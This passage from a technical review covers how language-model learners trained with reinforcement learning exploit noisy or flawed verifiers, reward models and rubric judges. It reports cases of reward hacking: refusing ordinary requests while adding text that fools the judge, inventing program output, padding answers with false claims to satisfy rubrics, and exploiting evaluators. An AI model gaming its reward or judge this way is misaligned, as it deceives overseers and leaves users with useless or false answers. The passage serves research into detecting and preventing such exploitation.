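The expected reward for a given program is the same in all four noisy rows, but the advantages differ. If four rollouts have advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1, reversing the whole group turns them into −1, +1, +1 and −1. When this happens 10% of the time, the average update keeps its direction but shrinks to 80% of its normal size. A group whose answers are all right or all wrong produces no update, whether or not it is reversed.

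Scattered errors give different rewards to answers that deserve the same one. Suppose one answer in a group of 16 is right and the verifier has a 10% chance of misjudging each answer. On average, it will accept 0.9 right answers and 1.5 wrong ones. These errors average out over many groups, but they make each update less reliable. That could explain the lower scores in the last two rows, though the size of the difference is uncertain because each row has only two runs.

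The learner tolerated surprisingly high rates of whole-group errors. The figures here average two late evaluations of each run, and the score without supervisor errors was 89.0%.

| Groups reversed | Change from clean score (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The title's "good enough" therefore slightly overstates the result. At a 20% error rate, the true loss could be nearly 3 points, and the intervals reflect only differences between training runs, all of which used the same 90 problems. The noise also never affected the penalty for bad formatting. A reply without a properly marked block of code always received −0.25, so even at a 50% error rate the reward favoured replies in the right format. Some of the learner's tolerance for errors may come from learning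 that format.

Plesner's experiment can't show whether false positives are worse than false negatives. When the researchers gave the two errors different rates, they drew the errors for the whole group at once, so swapping the rates doesn't change the mix of advantages.

Lv and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, trained models on mathematics with PPO and flipped the rewards question by question. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% on clean rewards. At 50%, where J = 0, it learned nothing, as the equation predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of questions flipped, although J was 0.4 and the equation predicts slow improvement. Tolerance to noise evidently also depends on the learner, which J doesn't capture.

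### When the mistakes come from a model

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models, which read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 87.1%, close to the 90.0% it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, Qwen3 8B peaked at 70.4% after 39 steps and ended at 65.2%. They did only one training run with each verifier.

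Both verifiers accepted more than 90% of the correct programs they saw, but a smaller share of the programs the small verifier accepted were correct. This difference doesn't isolate the cause of the lower score, because each verifier judged programs from the learner it was training, and a learner that writes more bad programs gives its verifier more chances to accept one. The scores the small verifier gave also kept rising while performance on the real tests fell, which could be a sign that the learner was exploiting it.

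Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, trained four models on mathematics using rewards from either a rule-based checker or a language-model judge. All four had lower average scores across six tests when trained with the judge. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, started at 12.6% and rose to 15.9% with the checker, but fell to 8.7% with the judge.

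Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result from another study, in which judges that were at least 92% accurate improved the learner, while those that were 81% accurate or less left it worse than before training. A judge that was 81% accurate on both correct and incorrect answers would have a J of 0.62, so random errors at that rate should have slowed the learner without making it worse.

This is probably because a model's errors depend on what it is judging. Suppose a judge has a J of 0.9 on the 70% of questions that the learner already answers well, and −0.3 on the rest. Its average J is 0.54, which looks good even though the judge pushes the learner the wrong way on the hard questions and the learner has little left to gain on the easy ones.

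Errors in real checkers can also be almost harmless. Gupta and Joshi report that incomplete tests for basic Python problems inflated one learner's training reward by 8.4 points but changed its held-out accuracy by only 0.2. The learner received credit for some incorrect programs, but these false positives didn't become more common over 800 training steps.

### Wrong labels that match the learner's mistakes

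An answer key, like a judge, can be wrong. If a key's errors come from a model, they may match the learner's usual mistakes. Zhu and Kang studied this case in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) by replacing correct labels with wrong answers that the learner had given.

Suppose the learner answers a question correctly half the time, makes one particular mistake 30% of the time and makes other mistakes the remaining 20%. If the checker's label is a wrong number that the learner never produces, the checker rejects every answer. J, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, is then zero, and no update follows. If the label is instead the learner's most common mistake, the checker rejects every right answer and accepts 60% of the wrong ones. J is then −0.6, and training reinforces the mistake.

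A question with flipped rewards has an even lower J, because the checker accepts every wrong answer and rejects every right one. But random flips are equally likely on every question, so training on similar questions with correct rewards can offset them. Mistakes that follow a pattern are harder to offset. If the learner confuses permutations with combinations, an answer key built from its own answers is likely to repeat that confusion on many questions.

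According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhu and Kang found that such labels lowered accuracy, averaged over five mathematics tests, by 1.5 points when 10% were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong. The share of problems solved at least once in several attempts fell below the untrained model's. The loss grew steadily with the number of wrong labels, and even a small number reduced accuracy.

Those figures don't show directly that aligned errors are worse than random ones at the same rate, because the studies of random errors used other models and tasks. A learner trained on completely flipped rewards would also lose far more than 9.8 points. The clearest difference is that, even at low rates, aligned errors do harm that more training won't undo.

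It is hard to make sure that labels meant to be wrong really are wrong. When Zhu and Kang collected answers that a checker had marked wrong, 16.4% were right. The checker had rejected them either because the official answer was incomplete or because it missed an equivalent form. Researchers who skip this check will overstate the noise rate the learner faced, which makes noise look safer than it is.

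### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right, so J was zero and accuracy should only have drifted. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised its score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent competition.

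Researchers still disagree about the reason. Shao's group pointed to clipping, which limits how much one round of updates can change a token's probability. With the limits that Plesner's group used, the probability can rise to at most 1.28 times its earlier value. A token at 1% can therefore rise only to 1.28%, while a token at 90% can never reach its limit because no probability exceeds 100%. Clipping blocks some increases for unlikely tokens but none for very likely ones, so random rewards end up strengthening whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason by writing code, and Shao's group thought random rewards had strengthened that habit.

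A second explanation is that the model had seen the test. Given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. On a test that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination, but its authors believe that their training data does not overlap with the model's. They argue that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, which is how widely it spreads its probability over possible answers.

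Others attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model, because the effect of clipping looks too small to explain them and some models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* supports a version of this. It trained an OLMo-2 model on strings of random tokens, with random rewards. Results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the random tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Two versions of the OLMo-2 model also changed by different amounts when trained on identical rollouts and rewards. The instruction seems to draw out useful behaviour that the model already has, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

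These explanations can all be partly true. None of them implies that a random supervisor teaches the model anything about which answers are right, and in the other experiments random rewards did very little. Rad's learner gained 0.6 points on code at J = 0, and Lv's learned nothing at a 50% flip rate. But for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, random rewards can produce nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. If an experiment finds that this model still improves on this test under a bad supervisor, the improvement may not depend on the supervisor's judgments. A control run with random rewards would show whether it does.

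### Correcting for known error rates

If errors are random and their rates are known, a developer can adjust the verdicts before training on them. Cai's group developed two ways to do this. The *backward correction* replaces each verdict R, which is 0 or 1, with

$$\hat R=\frac{R-\text{FPR}}{J}$$

For the verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the corrected value of an acceptance is (1 − 0.3)/0.6 = 1.17 and that of a rejection is −0.5. Right answers then average 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, and wrong answers average 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. The drawback is that dividing by a small J makes the corrected values large. For a verifier that accepts 50% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, J is 0.1 and the corrected values are +6 and −4, so individual errors would cause large swings in the updates.

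The *forward correction* needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). It weights accepted answers by FNR and rejected ones by FNR − 1, which are +0.1 and −0.9 in the example. Right answers then get an average weight of zero, and wrong ones get −0.6. Training makes the wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for the right ones.

Both corrections amount to subtracting a constant from the verdict, and the backward one also divides by J. In basic reinforcement learning, subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average update. The average update from uncorrected verdicts is therefore already in the right direction, as Rad's analysis implies for any J above zero. A correction can still reduce random variation, and dividing by J restores the reward's weight relative to a KL penalty.

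GRPO would remove even this effect, because its group normalization turns 1.17 and −0.5 back into the same advantages as 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore feed the corrected values straight into the update. Their corrected runs also differ from the uncorrected ones in normalization, which may account for some of the benefit.

The false-negative rate during training was estimated by sending a random sample of the rule-based checker's rejections to TinyV, a small verifier model that checks for correct answers the rules missed. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics tests.

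| Learner | Rules alone | Rules with rechecks | Rechecks and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rules alone. Using TinyV's judgments directly as rewards lowered accuracy for three of the four learners, so the small model was more useful for estimating an error rate than for overruling individual verdicts. The forward correction worked about equally well when the researchers deliberately gave it a somewhat wrong rate. The backward correction got worse when they overestimated the rates, because overestimates make the divisor too small.

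In another test, the verifier's errors depended on an answer's format. It accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format, but rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others, so J was either 0.75 or 0.35. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 20.3% to 17.6% when trained without correction, and rose to 31.9% with the forward correction. Under the simple model, a positive J should have produced at least some improvement even without correction, so something outside that model must have mattered. One possible cause is that a given answer always received the same verdict, so seeing it again could not average out the error.

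The forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's labels even when they gave it the true noise rate. An error rate shows how many labels are wrong, but not which ones. The sign of J is reversed on questions whose labels match the learner's own mistakes, and no single adjustment applied to every question can fix these without spoiling the rest. Only checking the labels again worked.

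## What happens when the learner can exploit the supervisor's errors?

An exploitable error is a false positive that depends on a feature of the answer, such as its length or a particular phrase. The learner gets more undeserved reward by writing more answers with that feature. The supervisor's error rate then rises during training, and accuracy can stop improving or fall below where it started. The learner learns nothing from random errors, because changing its answers doesn't make them more likely.

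### Overoptimising a reward model

The classic measurements come from Gao and colleagues, who trained learners against small reward models and scored them with a larger "gold" one. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are fitted constants. The slope of this curve is α − β log d − β, which reaches zero at

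$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

At that peak, the gold score is βd\*. It falls back to its starting value at a distance of e·d\*, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.8, where d = 4.5 and the divergence is about 20. At a divergence of 148, the whole gain is gone. In Gao's experiments, larger reward models had a lower β and nearly the same α. Lowering β to 0.36 in the example raises the peak to 2.1 and moves it to a divergence of 35. A better supervisor therefore makes the peak higher and later, but the score still falls afterward.

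Random noise can't produce that fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. The gold score then rises half as fast as the proxy score, but it keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers becoming unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better because that was true in its training data, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

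The learner's size mattered little. Learners with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. However, Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a supervisor, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

One remedy is to retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons as the learner changes. If k successive reward models share the distance d equally, the final gold score rises by βd log k under the formula. In the example with β = 0.4, using four reward models instead of one would add about 2.5 at the distance where the score previously peaked, more than doubling it. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

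Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits results from methods such as DPO when GPT-4 judges the answers. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between drift and win rate but didn't stop the overoptimisation.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

A reward model's mistakes are hard to list, so Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted known mistakes in an otherwise perfect checker. They trained two models to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training ran for up to 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using four rollouts per problem. The table shows how often a single attempt was right on 500 new problems.

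| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything with a stock polite opening | 64.3% | 54.3% |
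| Accepts anything that names a programming language | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly caused a *delay*, meaning that the learner reached a similar accuracy later. One exception was OLMo, which was still well behind at the end when the checker randomly rejected half of its right answers. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo learned to write text that the language detector misclassified. That checker's J was close to zero at the start, so the simple model of random errors would have predicted almost no progress.

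The tolerant checker and the polite opening produced a plateau. Within about 50 steps, the tolerant checker was accepting nearly all of the learner's wrong answers. Most groups of rollouts then produced no update, so training stalled while the learner was still making small arithmetic errors. Part of Qwen's improvement to 64.3% may come from more consistent answers rather than better arithmetic, because sampling the untrained model less randomly raises its accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%.

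The last row shows a *collapse*. The learner began to write programs that it couldn't run and made up their output, rather than just adding the rewarded word to its usual working. After training, Qwen got at least one correct answer in 16 attempts on only 4% of problems, compared with 86% before.

The same patterns appeared with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. But a model that had already been trained to follow instructions behaved differently. It never happened to name the programming language, so that error did no harm. Accepting near misses, which had caused a plateau before, now generally caused a collapse. Egashira and colleagues think the model could already get close to the right answer, so the tolerant checker put little pressure on it to improve.

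### Why the error rate is a poor guide

Egashira's group explain the different outcomes by how often the rewarded behaviour occurs before training and whether it tends to accompany right answers. They measure the second with a quantity they call *conditional advantage*:

$$C(t)=\mathbb{E}\left[A^*(y)\mid y\text{ contains }t\right]$$

Here t is the trigger, and A\*(y) is the advantage that a perfect checker would give answer y. Suppose four rollouts have true advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. A phrase that appears only in the first and last has a conditional advantage of +1. A phrase that appears only in the middle two has a conditional advantage of −1, and one that appears only in the first two has a conditional advantage of 0.

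To test the idea, the researchers chose about 60 three-word phrases that the untrained model already used in 5–15% of its answers. For each phrase they trained a model with a checker that accepted any answer containing it. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a number to the running total | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
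| Introduces the first addition | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| Announces a check | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| Repeats part of the instructions | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The phrases in the first and last rows were almost equally common, so the two checkers would have had similar error rates at the start. Both had a J of roughly 0.85 or higher, which would predict nearly normal learning. But a learner that is right 80% of the time without the phrase gets 80% of the reward, and it gets 100% if it includes the phrase, so it learns to use the phrase more often. The phrase in the first row is part of a correct method, so the learner used that method more often too. The phrase in the last row led the learner to keep repeating the instructions and never give an answer.

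Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear. Egashira and colleagues attribute this to training strengthening correct answers, which mostly lacked the phrase. This explanation is incomplete, because the faulty checker also rewarded the phrase whenever it appeared. But with four rollouts per problem, a phrase that occurs in 5.9% of rollouts appears in only about 22% of groups, compared with 42% for a phrase that occurs in 12.8%, so training has fewer chances to reinforce the rarer phrase.

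Reducing the checker's errors can make the learner less accurate. When the researchers had the checker accept near misses only above the right answer, or only below it, the learner's final accuracy was lower than when the checker accepted both. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at first, but it rewarded the learner for consistently overestimating or underestimating.

Making an exploit unreliable helped much more. When the checker accepted answers naming the programming language only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the learner did almost as well as with a perfect checker. Once a learner is right more than half the time by doing the arithmetic, an exploit that works half the time is rewarded less often than doing the arithmetic.

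### Occasional use of a trusted verifier

A developer may be able to use a reliable verifier for some of the training steps. Egashira's group tested this by alternating the faulty verifier with a perfect one. When they used the perfect verifier every tenth step, errors that had made learning plateau mostly just delayed it. For the error that had caused a collapse, this only slowed the decline, and preventing it required the perfect verifier every second step.

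In most cases the learner kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. The faulty checker then accepted every answer and had no further effect, so only the steps with the perfect checker improved the learner. If one step in ten uses the perfect checker, a 500-step run has 50 such steps. A control run with those 50 steps alone would show whether the other 450 contributed anything.

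### Judges that reason

A judge that reasons before giving a score might be harder to fool than a simpler one. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using a design based on Gao's. Their gold judge, the large reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to general instructions from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these small judges gave a score immediately, and others first learned to copy the gold judge's written reasoning. The researchers then used the small judges to train three learners with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and had the gold judge score the results on 1,000 held-out instructions.

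When the judges didn't reason, the results looked like Gao's curves. Most learners eventually got the maximum score from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but none prevented it, even at 14 billion parameters. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either.

With judges that had copied the gold judge's reasoning, the gold scores, which were the design's measure of success, kept rising. They rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

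The researchers then read the answers of a Llama-3.1-8B learner trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. In all 100 examples they inspected, the learner declined an ordinary request and added text that misled the judge into approving the refusal. The answers were useless to a user, yet the gold judge rated them highly, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to describe the trick.

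Other judges made the same mistake. In Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. This learner scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the harder general prompts. A similar learner, whose training judge compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts.

The reasoning judges had therefore not stopped reward hacking. The learner had found outputs that fooled both the training judge and the gold judge, so the gold score no longer revealed the problem. One likely reason is that the training judge, in learning to copy the gold judge's reasoning, also copied its weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without that reasoning to copy, the learners fooled the training judge but not the gold judge. However, the outputs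 also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in training either judge, so different models must share some weaknesses.

Learners got higher scores from the gold judge when the judges that trained them reasoned longer. Judges that wrote about 980 tokens before scoring produced better learners by this measure than judges that wrote about 200, and judges that wrote about 40 produced the worst. But because the gold judge could itself be fooled, we can't tell from these scores which learner gave users better answers. The reasoning also took a lot of compute. Liu's group ran the judge on as many GPUs as they used to train the learner, and 1,200 steps took about 120 hours.

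### Rubrics and the judges that apply them

A rubric breaks a judgment into smaller questions, but a judge can still answer those questions wrongly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the verdicts. Every 25 steps, the researchers counted how many of the criteria the judge had newly marked as met were rejected by the whole panel.

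| Judge and subject | Share of new credits rejected, early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 39% | 65% |
| Weak, science | 63% | 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 15–21% throughout | no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 19–28% throughout | no upward trend |

Before training, false positives made up only 10.3% of the weak judge's verdicts in medicine. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because new credits include borderline verdicts that flip from one check to the next. But the increase during training suggests exploitation, especially since the strong judge showed no such trend. On HealthBench, the medical learner trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The learner trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

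The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but both made the same kinds in almost the same proportions. They gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, and accepted related points in place of the required ones.

Stopping early is another remedy, if a developer can tell when to stop. The weak judge's reward didn't help with this because it kept rising until training ended. Mahmoud and colleagues developed a signal that needs no outside judge. The learner writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in view, and the researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. As the learner picks up what the rubric asks for, the two probabilities move closer together. In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The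 researchers trained only one model for each combination of judge and subject, so the timing may vary in other runs.

Even a perfect judge can't enforce a criterion that the rubric leaves out. With the rubric, the panel preferred the medical learner trained with the strong judge to the starting model on 85.8% of questions, but without a rubric, the same panel preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

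The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to what an answer should contain and only 8.6% to checking facts and avoiding faults. During training, the learner went from meeting 27.6% of the criteria for including content to meeting 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly. Its answers became longer and made more false claims. These are correlations, but they fit the incentives, because the learner could gain marks for adding material and lose few for getting it wrong. HealthBench has a similar imbalance, so a higher HealthBench score is weak evidence that the answers are better overall.

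When marks are added up, a learner can also make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. In the earlier example of a user with chest pain, the reply that failed to recommend an ambulance still got 0.66. One alternative is to give credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them. If calling an ambulance and naming a heart attack formed such a group, its score would drop to 0.41. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at every step, so that the learner never trains on a fixed target. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs the rubric before training starts.

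### How quickly learners find a bias

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in a rubric judge, much as Egashira's group planted errors in a checker. They added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a warm tone, a particular layout or praise for itself. They also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could see when the two scores began to diverge.

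The learner, Qwen3-4B, exploited the bias in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It generally started sooner when the feature favoured by the bias had appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones during the first 60 steps. On a set of instruction-following tasks, for example, the favoured words appeared slightly more often in good answers, and exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise appeared more often in bad answers, and exploitation didn't begin until step 478.

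Self-praise, the bias that took longest to find, did the most damage. On a separate test of instruction-following, the untrained model scored 31.7% and a model trained without any added bias scored 33.3%. Training with the favoured words lowered the score to 27.3%, and training with self-praise lowered it to 23.7%. The loss didn't show up on Arena-Hard, which relies on an AI judge. There, the self-praising model scored 10.5% and the model trained without added bias scored 8.5%.

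These results suggest that a short trial can miss a serious flaw in a supervisor, because a bias may have no visible effect for hundreds of steps. An alternative is to audit the run as it proceeds. Wang and colleagues built an agent that checks samples of the learner's inputs, outputs and scores for signs of exploitation, without prior knowledge of the judge's bias. According to Gupta and Joshi, it flagged all six runs in which exploitation had occurred. The result is promising, but the test was small, and someone still has to stop the run and repair the judge.

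### Rules, models and process rewards

The errors of rule-based verifiers are harder for learners to exploit. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang et al., 2025) compared rule-based and model-based verifiers on mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the answers the rules accepted were right, but that the rules missed 7–14% of right answers on average. A language model trained as a verifier was more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but when it was used for training, its reward began to diverge from true accuracy at around step 450. Training with the rules avoided this divergence, though it ended at a lower accuracy than it might have.

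The type of verifier also mattered. In up to 77.9% of cases, simple attacks fooled verifiers that write out their judgment, while verifiers that output only a score resisted them. During training, the learner exploited a verifier that wrote out its judgment but not one that gave only a score. But Liu's judges that gave scores without reasoning were easy to exploit, so leaving out the written judgment isn't enough to protect a verifier. Huang's verifiers could compare each answer with a known correct one, while Liu's judges had to assess open-ended replies, which probably left more room for exploitation.

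Fixed rules are safe only if they test what the developer cares about. Gupta and Joshi describe logic puzzles that required a model to find a general rule, but the checker tested only the model's classifications of the given examples. Models learned to list the classifications instead of finding a rule, and the checker's score and the true score diverged from about step 250. A stricter checker, which also tested logically equivalent versions of each puzzle, kept the two scores almost equal. The damage can be greater when a learner can interfere with the tests themselves. In one study, a small model exploited its evaluator in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Protecting the evaluator is often practical. In one set of tool-use tasks, hardening the graders cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% with no loss of task success.

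Process reward models have a similar weakness. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, 43% of a learner's gain in reward disappeared when the researchers rephrased its solutions, so the reward model had evidently been responding to the wording as well as the reasoning. In another study, using a process reward model to score finished answers lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter learner's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 71.1% to 31.2%. The researchers avoided this drop by checking final answers first and using the process reward model only when every rollout had failed. Setlur's successful runs also kept the reward for a correct final answer, which limits how much a learner can gain from steps that only look good.

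### Accuracy on a fixed test set

Developers usually choose a supervisor by measuring how often it agrees with trusted labels on a fixed set of answers. Liu's experiments show how uninformative this measure can be. In the table, an agreement score of 100 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Small judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Learners it trained, as scored by the gold judge |
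|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | High scores |

The gold judge gave low scores to learners trained by the judge with the highest agreement, and high scores to learners trained by a judge with almost the lowest. The second group earned its scores at least partly by exploiting the gold judge's errors, so no column in the table measures how useful the learners' answers were.

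A test of the judge can miss an error that the learner later exploits. Suppose a judge always accepts a certain kind of bad answer, which the untrained learner writes once in 10,000 attempts. A test set of 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of containing no example of it. Even if one appears, it lowers the judge's measured accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. A training run as long as Egashira's uses 128,000 rollouts, so the learner would write about 13 of these answers even if training did not make them more common. Each one that scores higher than the rest of its group makes the next more likely.

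The learner's answers also change in ways that make them harder to judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. The cited study didn't involve training, but a learner's wrong answers would presumably also become harder to catch as it improves. Test accuracy still helps rule out very inaccurate supervisors, which usually do harm, but it is a poor way to choose among fairly accurate ones. One verifier that was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker improved the trained learner by only 0.8 points.

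A more useful test is to search for answers that fool the judge. Some judges accept replies with no content. In one set of attacks that Gupta and Joshi describe, such replies fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time and OpenAI's o1 6.0% of the time, and larger judges weren't reliably harder to fool. Learners can find these replies on their own. By the end of one run, 94% of the learner's outputs consisted only of the same empty opening. In another experiment, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly to blank answers.

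In that last experiment, the researchers then *hardened* the judge by fine-tuning it on the attacks they had found. The average number of false positives per training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight earlier collapses across two datasets recurred. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, because a few collapsed runs had accounted for most of the errors. When the researchers searched for new attacks on the hardened judges, those attacks still succeeded 9–31% of the time.

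## How do errors pass from one model to the next?

Learners can find a supervisor's mistakes by trial and error, but errors can also pass between models without any search. A supervisor may overlook mistakes it would make itself, and a learner may copy a flaw from text its teacher wrote. If each model's output helps train the next model, a small flaw can grow over several generations.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

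A judge without an answer key relies on its own knowledge, so it tends to accept the answers it would have given. Suppose a judge and a learner each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly, and the judge accepts any answer that matches its own. If their mistakes are independent, the judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 7% of the wrong ones, which gives a Youden's J of 0.73.

Now suppose the judge repeats 60% of the learner's mistakes and gets the rest of those questions right. To be 80% accurate overall, it must be right on 90% of the questions the learner answers correctly. It then accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. J falls to 0.3, which makes the judge a much worse supervisor for this learner, even though its overall accuracy is unchanged.

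Studies from 2024 had found that language models acting as judges favour their own answers. Leaderboards that rely on a judge often deal with this by leaving the judge out of the ranking. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges also favour other models that resemble them. They measure resemblance with

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

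where c_obs is how often two models choose the same option, and c_exp is how often independent models with the same accuracies would do so. (The full version uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.) In the example, c_exp is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or 0.65. The judge that repeats the learner's mistakes agrees with it on 84% of questions, so κ is 0.54. For the independent judge it is zero.

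Nine AI judges marked answers from 39 models to questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test in many subjects, without seeing the correct answers. The judges tended to give higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this correlation reflects ability, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was right more often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% compared with 41%).

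The obvious remedy is a judge that makes different mistakes from the learner. Goel and colleagues found some support for this when they trained larger models on data labelled by smaller ones. The larger model gained more if the two were less alike to begin with. But dissimilar judges may be getting harder to find. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These findings are all correlations, and nobody has yet made a judge less similar to a learner while holding the judge's ability fixed.

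### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour a learner that has picked up its style. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the copies against one another.

Their leakage score compares how two judges rate the same pair of learners. If GPT-4o gives its own learner a 60% win rate and Gemini gives that learner 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is a fifth higher. The score is the average of this excess for the two learners. For GPT-4o and Gemini it was 23.6%, but it depended heavily on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

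| Judge's relation to the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself been trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
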